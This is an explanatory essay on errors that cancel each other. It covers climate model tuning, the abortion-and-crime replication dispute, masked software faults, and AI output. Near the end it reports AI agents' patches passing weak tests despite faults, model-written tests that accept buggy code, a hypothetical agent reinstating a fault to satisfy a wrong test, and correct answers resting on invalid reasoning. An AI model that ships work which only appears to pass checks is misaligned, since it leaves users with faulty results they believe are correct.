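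In some models the aerosol pattern looks much like the greenhouse pattern with the sign reversed. The IPCC acknowledges that if the two cannot be told apart, large greenhouse warming with large aerosol cooling would explain the observations as well as small greenhouse warming with almost no aerosol cooling. The timing of emissions helps to separate them, and estimates of greenhouse warming from different models were quite similar. But patterns are better at showing that greenhouse gases caused warming than at showing which model is right. Crook and Forster also tried to use them to find out which of their models had the right forcing and feedbacks, and the uncertainties were too large.

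### How developers tune models, and how cloud errors cancel

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are often around 100 kilometres wide, far larger than most clouds. Developers therefore represent clouds with approximate formulas, which contain uncertain numbers such as the rate at which droplets turn into rain. They tune these numbers so that, without any forcing, the modelled planet absorbs about as much energy as it gives off. Otherwise its temperature would drift.

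Tuning to past warming is less common and often less direct. The developers of a German model, MPI-ESM1.2, lowered its sensitivity to improve its match with the temperature record. Knutti suspects that developers more often let the record influence which formulas and forcing data they choose, or whether they include an uncertain effect such as dust.

Tuning has probably hidden errors in how climate models simulate the daily cycle of clouds. Clouds cool the surface by day, when they reflect sunlight, and warm it at night, when they trap heat, so their timing matters as well as their average amount. Yin and Porporato (2017), in *Hidden Warming Effects of Cloud Cycle Errors in Climate Models*, compared nine models with satellite records and with a reconstruction of past weather, at three-hour intervals from 1986 to 2005. The models' average cloud cover was good. But over land their clouds varied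 too little during the day, and most models missed the afternoon peak.

Yin and Porporato then estimated how such errors would affect surface temperature, using a simple energy-balance calculation. If cloud cover varies over the day by about 10% of its average, moving the middle of the cycle from noon to midnight warms the surface by 9.3 K. The models' timing errors were much smaller, but they should still have made the models too warm. The models' temperatures were nevertheless realistic. Yin and Porporato think developers had probably compensated without knowing it during tuning, by giving the clouds too much liquid water, which makes them reflect more sunlight. The models whose daily cycles should have caused the most warming did tend to have the most cloud water. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it is a correlation among a handful of models, and nobody retuned a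 model to see whether the excess water went away.

In *Machine learning disentangles bias causes of shortwave cloud radiative effect*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured such offsets in one Chinese climate model, FGOALS-f3-L. They trained a machine-learning program on both observations and model output to predict, from clouds' properties, how much sunlight they reflect. They then replaced the observed value of one property at a time with the climate model's value and recorded how the prediction changed. A positive number in the table means the error makes the planet absorb too much sunlight.

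| Source of error | Effect (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Too little cloud cover | +5.11 |
| Too little cloud when the sun is strong | +4.38 |
| Too much liquid water in clouds | −6.58 |
| Too much ice in clouds | −1.67 |
| Reflection from clear skies and the ground | −0.35 |
| Net error | +0.89 |
| Gross error | 18.09 |

The gross error is about 20 times the net error. If developers corrected only the liquid water and ice, the net error would rise to about 9 W/m², more than twice the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. The figures are for a single model, and some of the errors may be in the satellite data, but many models have a similar pattern, with low clouds over the ocean that are "too few, too bright".

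Compensating errors in a model's clouds can affect its predictions even if today's energy balance is right. Suppose real clouds cover 60% of an area and reflect 40% of the sunlight that hits them, while the model's clouds cover 50% and reflect 48%. Both reflect 24% of the area's total sunlight. If warming then removes clouds from 5% of the area, the share reflected falls by 2 percentage points in reality but by 2.4 in the model, so the model exaggerates this feedback by a fifth.

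The errors in FGOALS-f3-L also did not cancel everywhere. Over tropical land, the excess water and ice outweighed the shortage of cloud, so the clouds reflected too much sunlight. Over East Asia and the main storm tracks, the model had too little cloud, and the clouds reflected too little sunlight.

### Using cleaner air to separate the causes

Aerosol pollution and greenhouse gases moved together for much of the twentieth century, but aerosols are now falling while greenhouse gases continue to rise. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) argues that this change could resolve the disagreement over climate sensitivity. If the world halved its aerosols, the low-sensitivity model in the earlier table would eventually warm by 0.25 K and the high-sensitivity model by 0.64 K, even though their past warming is identical.

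Researchers have begun looking for this effect in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that the planet absorbs and the energy that it gives off. The imbalance has nearly doubled in two decades. So far, they disagree about how much of the increase comes from cleaner air:

- Hodnebrog, Myhre and Jouan (2024), in *Recent reductions in aerosol emissions have increased Earth’s energy imbalance*, used climate models and estimated that aerosol reductions added about 0.2 W/m² per decade between 2001 and 2019.
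- Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) used satellite data and found that the effect of aerosols on clouds alone added 0.33 W/m² per decade over most of the ocean.
- *The role of reduced aerosol masking from air pollutant emission reductions* (2026) used two climate models and put the forcing from cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2023 at 0.16 W/m².
- Park and Soden (2026), in *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth’s energy imbalance*, used observations and found almost no effect. Aerosols had declined in the Northern Hemisphere, but wildfires and volcanoes had added more in the Southern Hemisphere.

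Climate model estimates cannot settle the question alone, because the strength of the aerosol effect in those models is in doubt. A model with stronger aerosol cooling will show a larger forcing from the same reduction in pollution. Satellite estimates avoid this problem, but the two in the list contradict each other.

The disagreement also revives the trade-off between climate sensitivity and aerosol forcing. The University of Miami's *Earth's growing heat imbalance driven more by clouds than air pollution* (2025), an account of Park and Soden's work, attributes the trend to cloud changes caused by surface warming and natural variability. To the extent that warming caused those changes, clouds are amplifying it, which points to a higher sensitivity. If cleaner air changed the clouds instead, the same observations are evidence of a strong aerosol forcing. Soden and Park's conference abstract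 *Aerosols, Clouds and Recent Trends in Earths Energy Imbalance* (2026) still describes the effect of aerosols on clouds as the largest uncertainty in historical human-caused forcing, and one that limits estimates of sensitivity.

In the meantime, modellers can test the aerosol component separately. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of standard tests for climate models, includes a compulsory run in which only aerosols change. The model must cool, and its aerosol forcing in 2015 must lie between −2.0 and −0.5 W/m². The stated purpose is to catch models that reproduce past warming through compensating errors in aerosol and greenhouse forcing. The run checks the aerosol process itself, but the accepted range is wide. It would exclude the weakest aerosol forcing in CMIP5, −0.35 W/m², but accept both invented models, which have forcings of −1.0 and −1.6 W/m² and predictions that differ by 0.9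 K.

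## A replication dispute: the study of abortion and crime

Crime in the United States fell sharply and unexpectedly in the 1990s. In *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime* (2001), the economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt attributed about half of the fall to the legalisation of abortion. Abortion became legal in five states in 1970 and in the rest of the country in 1973, and crime began to fall roughly 18 years later. Donohue and Levitt proposed two mechanisms. Abortion makes later generations smaller, so there are fewer people at the ages when crime is most common (the cohort-size effect). It also reduces the number of unwanted children, who may be more likely to commit crimes as adults (the selection effect).

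Economists still disagree about whether this is right. Part of the dispute is about whether a coding error in one table offset a flaw in the data.

### The missing controls

Most of the paper compared states. Crime fell more in states with many abortions, but New York differs from Utah in many other ways. The final table was supposed to avoid this problem by comparing people of different ages in the same state and year, who had similar surroundings but whose mothers had used abortion at different rates. The equation was

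$$\ln(\text{arrests}) = \beta \times \text{abortion ratio} + \text{state-age} + \text{age-year} + \text{state-year} + \text{error}$$

The abortion ratio is the number of abortions per 1,000 live births around the time an age group was in the womb, and β is its estimated effect. The next three terms are controls. The state-year controls account for anything that affects all young people in a state in a given year, such as the local economy.

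The paper's equation included the state-year controls, but its code did not. Christopher Foote, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and his research assistant Christopher Goetz reported the omission in 2005, using the data and programs that Donohue and Levitt had put online. In the published version of their comment, *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime* (2008), Foote and Goetz also objected that the table used total arrests instead of arrests per person.

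Suppose births in a state rise by 10% one year for reasons unrelated to abortion, while the number of abortions stays the same. The abortion ratio falls from 200 to 182. Seventeen years later the state has about 10% more 17-year-olds and so about 10% more arrests of 17-year-olds. A low abortion ratio then goes with a high number of arrests, even if abortion has no effect on crime. Donohue and Levitt had used arrest totals because they thought no reliable state population figures existed for each year of age. Foote and Goetz pointed out that the Census Bureau has produced such figures for every year since 1980.

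### Two biases that can cancel

Leaving out the state-year controls can cause omitted-variable bias, which arises when an analysis ignores something that affects the outcome and also varies with the cause under study. Donohue and Levitt replied that their table also suffered from measurement-error bias, because their abortion figures were inaccurate. Random errors in measuring a cause pull its estimated effect towards zero.

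An invented example shows how the two can offset each other. Each kilogram of fertiliser adds 2 kg to a plot's crop. Farm B uses more fertiliser and has better soil, which adds 4 kg to the crop on every plot. Both farms keep careless records, which are always 1 kg too high or too low.

| Plot | Fertiliser used (kg) | Fertiliser recorded (kg) | Crop (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
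| A3 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| A4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| B2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| B3 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| B4 | 5 | 6 | 24 |

Fitting a straight line to the recorded amounts on all eight plots gives an effect of 2 kg per kilogram, which is correct. With the true amounts, the same method gives 3, because it counts some of the benefit of the better soil as an effect of the fertiliser. Comparing only plots on the same farm removes the effect of the soil, but with the recorded amounts it gives 1. On farm A, for example, the recorded amounts run from 0 to 4 kg while the true amounts run from 1 to 3, so the fertiliser seems half as effective as it is. Comparing plots within each farm using the true amounts gives 2.

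Controlling for the farm also makes the measurement error more harmful, because it removes the real difference between the farms but none of the errors. Errors account for a third of the variation in the records across all eight plots, but for half of it within each farm. In the abortion study, each state in each year corresponds to a farm. Donohue and Levitt could therefore accept that they had left out the controls and still argue that the corrected estimate was too small.

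### The estimates at each stage

The table shows Foote and Goetz's estimates of how arrests change when there are 100 more abortions per 1,000 births. A value of −0.025 means about 2.5% fewer arrests.

| Version | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2001 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| State-year controls added | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Population also added as a control | −0.004 | −0.007 |
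| Arrests per person instead | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| Arrests per person, with Donohue and Levitt's new abortion data | 0.001 | −0.021 |
| The same, with a second abortion measure to reduce error | −0.013 | −0.023 |

In *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime*, Donohue and Levitt (2008) thanked Foote and Goetz for finding the omission. They said correcting it made the estimates smaller but did not change their sign or statistical significance. The second row of the table shows this. The estimates fall almost to zero only when arrests are also measured per person.

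Foote and Goetz also had a problem with measurement error. In the third row, a 10% larger age group should have had about 10% more arrests, but the estimates implied only 6 or 7% more. They blamed errors in the population figures, which would also pull this estimate towards zero. Dividing arrests by population avoids the problem, because random errors in an outcome do not bias the estimated effect of a cause.

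Donohue and Levitt made three changes to the abortion data. They counted abortions by where the woman lived instead of where it took place, allowed for people who had moved between states since birth, and matched abortions more closely to dates of birth. In 2006 they wrote that the evidence was "as strong or stronger" than in their original paper. In Foote and Goetz's table, the new data restored three-quarters of the original estimate for violent crime but none of it for property crime. If the new data are right, the original violent-crime estimate contained errors that largely cancelled. The property-crime estimate shows no such pattern at this stage.

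The last row uses a second set of abortion figures, from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), as what economists call an instrument. This method relies roughly on only the variation that both sets share, so random mistakes in either one drop out. It works if the mistakes in the two sets are unrelated. But Donohue and Levitt had adjusted both sets for migration in the same way, so any error in that adjustment would affect both. The economist Ted Joyce (2009) also argued that the instrument's construction probably made it correlate with the regression's error term, in which case it would not remove the bias.

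### The dispute over significance and the other tests

The two sides also disagreed about whether the restored estimate for violent crime could be due to chance. The 17-year-olds of Massachusetts in 1991 are largely the same people as its 18-year-olds in 1992, so the two observations are not independent. Donohue and Levitt allowed for this by grouping observations of people born in the same state and year. Foote and Goetz grouped all observations from a state, because arrests in one age group may also be related to arrests in another. This raised the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.008 to 0.014. The estimate of −0.021 was then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

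Donohue and Levitt replied that grouping by state may exaggerate the uncertainty. Foote and Goetz agreed that it could, but noted that using too few groups can also understate the uncertainty, and that simulations suggest 51 groups (the states and Washington, DC) are enough. They also found that neither estimate in the last row of the table was significant with either grouping.

Joyce found that the estimates were not significant once he adjusted for the persistence of arrest rates from year to year. He also found no association between abortion and homicide rates by age, and questioned the assumption that states with more abortions had fewer unwanted births. In *Further Tests of Abortion and Crime*, he had already repeated the analyses of arrests and homicides by age that Donohue and Levitt published in 2001, 2004 and 2006. When he made the same adjustment there, the estimated effects either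 had the wrong sign or were small and insignificant.

The paper's comparisons between states, which did not depend on the faulty code, still showed a large effect. Foote and Goetz argued that these comparisons had omitted-variable bias. States with more abortions already had more crime between 1970 and 1984, before the people affected by legalisation were old enough to commit much of it. If the causes of that extra crime later faded, crime would have fallen most in those states even without legalisation. When Foote and Goetz allowed crime trends to depend on a state's earlier crime rate, the estimated effect of abortion fell by 77% for property crime and 52% for violent crime, and neither estimate was still significant.

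Donohue and Levitt replied that this result depended too much on Washington, DC, and on controls that let each region have its own crime pattern in each year. Without the regional controls, the effect of abortion was significant again. Foote and Goetz answered that the result held without Washington, and that simpler regional trends also made the effects on property and violent crime insignificant.

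Foote and Goetz's final test used national figures, which avoid differences between states and the problem of people moving between them. Age groups with more exposure to abortion had higher arrest rates, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Donohue and Levitt suggested that the crack cocaine epidemic could have hidden the benefit of abortion. Foote and Goetz got a similar result when they excluded the worst years of the epidemic, 1985 to 1992.

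### When a second correction comes after the first

The timing of Donohue and Levitt's new abortion data invites suspicion because they published it after Foote and Goetz had shown that correcting the code made the estimates much smaller. Most datasets have several defects, and researchers who keep correcting them until the original result returns have in effect chosen the last correction because it gave that result. This can add a new error that offsets an old one, as tuning a model can.

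In their defence, the old abortion data had real defects. If a woman travelled to another state for an abortion, the data assigned it to the wrong state. A researcher can recognise this mistake without knowing how correcting it will change the estimate.

The same suspicion applies to critics such as Foote and Goetz, who also chose their controls after seeing the original results. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, a study of 110 published papers, Brodeur et al. (2026) warn of "reverse specification searching", in which someone rechecking a study reports only the tests that make its result insignificant.

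Nobody can choose a method to suit data that do not exist yet, so new data offer a partial check on the original result. The two economists have since run similar regressions on data from 1997 to 2014, and almost all of these showed a larger effect of abortion than before. This makes it less likely that the original result came from picking a method that happened to suit the older data. It does not settle the argument about omitted variables, because the regressions could leave out something important in both periods.

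### What rerunning the code can reveal

Foote and Goetz began by rerunning Donohue and Levitt's original analysis and got exactly the published estimates and standard errors, so the table was reproducible by the usual standard. But their rerun omitted the same controls and used the same inaccurate abortion figures, because running the same code on the same data repeats any errors in either.

A programmer who worked only from the paper's equation would probably have included the state-year controls and found estimates of about −0.010 and −0.013. The difference from the published figures would have revealed the coding error. But new code would not have corrected the abortion data, and it would still have counted total arrests, because the paper described that method. Researchers who reused the old code with better abortion data would still have left out the controls.

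The fertiliser example shows why either check alone can mislead. Correcting only the code, so that it compares plots within each farm, gives 1, and correcting only the records gives 3. Both answers are worse than the original. Someone who makes only one of these corrections may therefore discover that something is wrong but misjudge the size of the effect.

### How often reproduction projects find coding errors

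Brodeur et al. led their study at the Institute for Replication, which organises teams of researchers to recheck published work. The 110 papers appeared in leading economics and political science journals in 2022 and 2023. The teams reproduced the results of more than 85% of them from the authors' data and code, but found coding errors in about 25%, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages. One error was an incomplete set of interaction terms, the same general kind of mistake as in the abortion study.

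At most of the journals, staff run the authors' code before publication and check that its output matches the paper, but they do not look for coding errors. The true share of papers with errors is probably higher than 25%, because many authors did not provide their raw data or the code that prepared it, and the teams may have missed some errors.

An earlier report on the same project, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), lists 26 papers with errors, 10 of which had errors in their control variables. Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different software or without looking at the authors' code. Of 24 such attempts, 11 gave identical results, 10 had minor differences and 3 had major ones.

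Many conclusions survived further testing. When the teams made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. With new data, which few teams used, the figure was 87%. The median estimate was 99% of its original size, but some estimates changed substantially. About 16% at least doubled, 9% fell by half or more, and 6% changed sign. These figures cover all the new analyses, so they do not show how often a conclusion survived the correction of a coding error. The sample also drew disproportionately from journals that require authors to share data, and more experienced teams found results less robust.

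In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues tested 145 papers from a wider range of fields, published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if it was within 15% of the original.

| What the analysts used | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 88.1% | 75.0% |
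| Authors' data, new code | 72.9% | 43.2% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources, new code | 38.1% | 11.0% |

The lower rates for new code and rebuilt data do not prove that the original papers were wrong, because the analysts may have made mistakes or the papers may not have described their methods fully. Miske and colleagues also stress that a successful reproduction does not show that a finding is correct.

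AI systems can now do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives agents the original data and code for 54 papers. Agents that run the code as written will reproduce any faults in it.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, instead gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, without the code or the results. The three best systems matched the direction of the original estimates 85 to 91% of the time. Another AI system then looked for the causes of discrepancies, including contradictions between a paper and its code. Most discrepancies were caused by incomplete descriptions in the papers. But the system investigated only numbers that differed from the published ones, so it would miss two errors in the original code that cancelled, because a correct new program would match the published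 result.

None of these projects reports how many errors offset each other. Brodeur and colleagues classify errors by the part of the analysis they affected, and some of the papers they examined contained more than one. To count offsetting errors, the teams would have to correct each error separately, then all of them together, and compare the estimates.

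## Software: faults that leave the test result unchanged

Offsetting errors are much easier to study in software than in published research because researchers have large collections of programs in both faulty and corrected versions. They can run both versions on the same input, see where the values first differ, and check whether the difference reaches the output.

Most software tests are outcome checks. They run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected value. The line of code that makes the comparison is called an assertion.

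### Three conditions for a fault to show

A fault makes the output wrong only if the faulty code runs, it makes some stored value wrong, and the wrong value affects the output. In 1992 the computer scientist Jeffrey Voas named these conditions execution, infection and propagation.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a small program that finds the middle of three numbers, x, y and z. When y is the smallest and z the largest, the program should choose x, but a faulty line makes it choose y. Suppose a later step reports whether the middle number is positive.

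| x, y, z | True middle number | Program's middle number | Final report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Right | The faulty line did not run |
| 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | Right | The line ran, but x and y are equal |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | Right | The value is wrong but still positive |
| 2, −1, 3 | 2 | −1 | Wrong | The wrong value reached the output |

Coincidental correctness means that the faulty code runs but the output is still right. It is weak if no stored value becomes wrong, as with 3, 3 and 5, and strong if one does but the output is still right, as with 2, 1 and 3. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) calls the strong kind failed error propagation.

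Neither kind requires compensating errors. The program above has only one fault, which either has no effect or has one that disappears before it reaches the report. Correcting the fault would therefore not make any correct report wrong.

### Two defects that cancel

Kelly's *Two Wrongs Can Make a Right (and Are Difficult to Fix)* describes an application that saves its data to a file and reads it back later. The documentation names one field TimeToDie, but the code that writes the file and the code that reads it both use TimeToLive by mistake.

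| Name in the writing code | Name in the reading code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TimeToLive | TimeToLive | Works |
| TimeToDie | TimeToLive | Field not found |
| TimeToLive | TimeToDie | Field not found |
| TimeToDie | TimeToDie | Works |

If the code that saves a value and the code that reads it back use the same wrong name for it, the errors cancel whatever the value is, so more tests that save and reload values will not help. The errors no longer cancel when a new program that follows the documentation tries to read the file. Comparing the names in a saved file with the documentation would easily reveal the mistake. Even correcting both pieces of code can cause trouble, because files saved earlier still contain the old name.

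In another of Kelly's examples, a function reports failure when it has succeeded, but the calling code never checks the report. Adding the missing check makes the program treat successes as failures, while correcting only the false report does no harm. The missing check hides the false report but is not offset by it, so a real failure would still go unnoticed.

Kelly also describes a real case that Allan Klumpp, the principal designer of the Apollo 11 lunar module's software, disclosed in an interview. A bug in the engine control software should have made the lander unstable, but another bug compensated for it. Apollo 11 and Apollo 12 landed on the Moon with this software before anyone found either bug.

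### What happens to real faults in Java programs

Defects4J is a public collection of real faults from six open-source Java projects. Each fault comes with its correction and the developers' tests.

Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 of these faults. They first tested single methods, the named units of code that make up a Java program. A test generator produced inputs that ran the faulty lines up to about 1,000 times per fault, and the researchers compared stored values in the faulty and corrected versions.

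In 54% of the 258,372 runs, the fault had a visible effect outside the method. In all the others, the faulty code ran without making any stored value wrong. The researchers found no run in which a value became wrong inside a method and the error then disappeared before the method finished.

One reason errors reach the result is that many faults lie very close to the method's output. In about 35% of the methods, the correction changed the line that returns the result or added a condition that returns a result or stops with an error. In others, nothing between the fault and the result could remove the error. Artificial faults behaved differently, and their errors disappeared in about 3.7% of runs. This difference matters for audits that rely on such faults.

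Errors disappeared more often when Jahangirova and colleagues ran a whole program. They ran Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript code, on thousands of real JavaScript files. The files triggered 22 of its 132 faults, in 528 runs. The output was wrong in 424 of those runs, and in 60 (11.4%) a value became wrong but the output stayed right. All 60 came from four faults, and 41 from just one, so another set of faults could easily give a very different percentage.

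Abou Assi and colleagues used the developers' own tests instead. For each of 395 faults, they added a check that recorded whether the faulty code ran and, where possible, a second that recorded whether that code produced a wrong value. The table covers the tests that entered a method containing a fault.

| What happened | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| The test failed | 930 |
| The test passed although a value became wrong (strong) | 35,466 |
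| The test passed and the faulty code ran without making a value wrong (weak) | 56,274 |
| The test passed without running the faulty code | 27,642 |

Strong coincidental correctness occurred in about 30% of the tests that entered a faulty method, and weak in about 47%. There were 38 strong cases for every failing test, but this ratio depends heavily on Closure Compiler, which supplied almost 90% of the tests. Without it, there were about 7 strong cases for every failing test, though the share of strong cases was still 31%.

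The 30% doesn't necessarily contradict Jahangirova and colleagues, who found no such cases in single methods, because they compared everything visible outside the method as soon as it finished. A developer's test may run many other methods before it checks anything, and Closure Compiler's tests ran 734 different methods on average. A developer's test can also pass because its assertions don't check the incorrect value. Abou Assi and colleagues counted this as coincidental correctness too, so some of their strong cases may be incomplete tests rather than errors that disappeared.

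To find out where errors disappear, Abou Assi and colleagues compared stored values at the end of the faulty method in two other Java programs, JTidy and NanoXML. In all 464 strong cases they examined, from nine faulty versions, the error was still present when the faulty method finished and disappeared later. The sample of faults is small, but the finding agrees with the results for single methods in Defects4J.

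Errors can disappear when a calculation discards information. In an example from Jahangirova and colleagues, a program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3. For an input of 5, it gets 15 instead of 7. The next step keeps only the remainder after division by 4, which is 3 in both cases. Abou Assi and colleagues found that the program usually ran more steps after the fault, including more remainder operations and conditions, when a test passed despite a wrong value than when a test failed. The pattern was strong in four of the six projects and weak in the other two.

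Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that tests of a whole system should also check intermediate results. For single methods, they think developers should concentrate on better assertions about the output.

### How often one fault masks another

Both Defects4J studies examined one fault at a time. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce studied combinations of faults in *The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017). Their composite fault hypothesis is that a test which detects a fault in isolation will very probably still detect it when the program contains other faults.

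Suppose a program has two steps, g and then h, with a fault in each. A test detects the fault in g when h is correct, so the faulty g must be giving h a wrong value. The fault in h masks this only if the faulty h turns the wrong value into exactly the output that a correct program would have produced. If h has n possible outputs and the faulty h is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability of this is 1/n. The test therefore still detects the fault with probability

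$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The probability of masking is 50% if the output can only be yes or no, and 0.1% if there are 1,000 possible outputs.

In this theory, adding more faults does not make masking more likely, because a later fault can uncover an error that an earlier one hid. Suppose each step has ten possible outputs, so that 10% of errors are masked after the second fault. After a third fault, a tenth of these errors stay masked, which is 1% of all errors. The third fault also masks a tenth of the other 90%, which is 9%, so the total is still 10%.

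The theory makes several assumptions:

- The program splits into steps with one fault in each.
- Every step has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, and always produces an output.
- A faulty step has the same possible inputs and outputs as the correct one.
- Every possible faulty version of a step is equally likely.

Some pairs of faults do not fit the first assumption. For example, a line should swap two values, but a programmer writes each value in the other's place. Together, the two mistakes leave both values where they were, which neither mistake would do alone. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a pair as a new fault, which the theory does not cover.

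The last assumption is unrealistic, because faulty code usually resembles correct code. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this resemblance should make masking even rarer. A slightly faulty h will handle most values as the correct h does, and the correct h did not mask the error.

They tested the hypothesis on Apache Commons, a group of open-source Java projects. They took the latest version of each of 25 projects, undid one past change at a time, and kept each reversal that made at least one test fail as a fault. They then combined these faults at random into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that had detected the faults separately also detected the pair (95% confidence interval 99.8% to 100%). Every pair still made at least one of those tests fail, so no pair cancelled completely.

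For one project, Commons Math, Gopinath and colleagues combined up to 64 faults at once, and about 99% of the tests still detected them. On average, the share of tests lost to masking rose from 0.4% with two faults to 1.4% with 64. The theory predicts no such rise, but masking was still rare.

The project Commons BeanUtils was an exception. On average, 4.8 tests detected the separate faults there, but only 1.6 detected the pair. It barely affected the overall average because it had only five usable faults, and so at most ten pairs.

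This experiment gives one of the few direct estimates of how often two faults mask each other, and it suggests that unrelated faults rarely do. But it covers only faults that a test could detect separately, and it included past changes of every kind, so some of its "faults" may be missing features rather than mistakes. It also paired faults at random, which makes a common cause unlikely. In Kelly's file example, by contrast, the same programmer may have copied the wrong name from one piece of code to the other, which is far more likely than two people independently choosing the same wrong name. A developer who adjusts one part of a program until the tests pass can also create a fault that cancels another, much as tuning does in a scientific model.

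### AI-written code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which AI agents try to fix reported problems in real software. An agent succeeds if its patch, the change it makes to the code, passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked 11,041 successful patches from 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 with stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

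Yu and colleagues built these tests with a language model, which first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and further tests to reject them. Some of the new tests were too strict because they required details of the reference solution that a correct patch need not share. The researchers found this problem in 53 tasks and corrected the tests. When they excluded those tasks instead, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

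One task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. A correct patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped this step but passed because the password in the original test was already text. This is weak coincidental correctness from a single fault. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Better-chosen inputs exposed the faults, so these results are evidence of weak tests, but they do not show that any faults cancelled.

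*UTBoost* (2025) had already found wrong patches that passed weak tests. Its additional tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) on 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The original tests for those tasks were known to be inadequate, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. When Yu and colleagues ran the same additional tests on their 11,041 patches, only 105 (about 1%) failed. The number of wrong patches researchers find depends on how thoroughly they test.

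Language models now often write both the code and its tests, so the same mistake can appear in both. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,066 hard-to-detect faults in code written by five models. AI-written tests triggered about a third of them, meaning that the faulty program's output differed from a correct program's. But the tests flagged only 1 to 2% of the faults, mainly because their assertions were wrong. When the researchers hid the code and had a model write new assertions from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The researchers deliberately chose difficult faults, so these rates do not describe AI-written code in general.

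A model that generates tests from faulty code may treat the code's behaviour as correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes code that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same letters, even if the program stores them in different formats. A test generated from a faulty version accepted the wrong behaviour.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that when models wrote tests after producing faulty code in the same conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the models worked from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference, which suggests that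 the assertions were responsible. However, the researchers did not directly check how many assertions were wrong.

Suppose a shop wants to give 10% off orders of $100 or more. A model writes code that gives the discount only on orders above $100, and then writes a test that checks that a $100 order costs $100. The test passes, although the right price is $90. If someone corrects only the code, the test fails, and an agent that assumes the test is correct might put the fault back.

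The faults in the code and the test cancel, so the test passes, but the customer still pays $10 too much. This is the closest example of compensating errors in the recent evidence. None of these studies measures how often two faults inside AI-written code cancel and leave its output correct, as errors in a mathematical solution can cancel and leave the final answer correct.

Writing the tests first prevents faulty code from influencing them. Even then, the tests in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues missed about three-quarters of the faults. A model that misreads a task when it writes the tests may also misread it the same way when it writes the code.

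## Language models: how often a correct answer rests on faulty steps

A language model usually writes out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, check only the answer, so counting the correct answers that rest on an invalid step requires reading the traces. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, but their results differ widely, partly because they define a flaw in different ways.

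*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that only one of 50 correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems came from incorrect reasoning. Another six had smaller defects, such as a badly written equation. The researchers thought the model rarely reached a correct answer by chance because it had no list of options to choose from. Flawed steps are more common behind correct answers to harder problems. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found them in 3.5% of correct answers to grade-school problems and 51.8% of correct answers to their hardest set.

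### Flawed solutions from open models in 2025

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. The solutions came from two kinds of open model, Meta's general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models that Alibaba had trained for mathematics. The problems came from high-school competitions (the MATH benchmark), the AIME, and olympiads (Omni-MATH). The checkers marked a correct answer as flawed if the model had skipped essential steps, reasoned illogically, miscalculated, or misunderstood a concept or the question.

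For the largest Qwen model, the share of correct answers that rested on faulty steps rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On the AIME, this share was much higher for the Llama models than for the Qwen models. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. In one AIME problem about overlapping sets, it described seven steps, such as deriving and simplifying a formula, but carried out none of them before giving the right answer, 245.

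Wang and colleagues let the models write up to 256 solutions to each problem and had a second model choose among them. More attempts produced more correct answers, but some of these still rested on faulty steps. The share with faulty steps was especially high when a problem counted as solved if any one attempt had the right answer. This is to be expected, because a model that makes many attempts at a problem it cannot solve will sometimes reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

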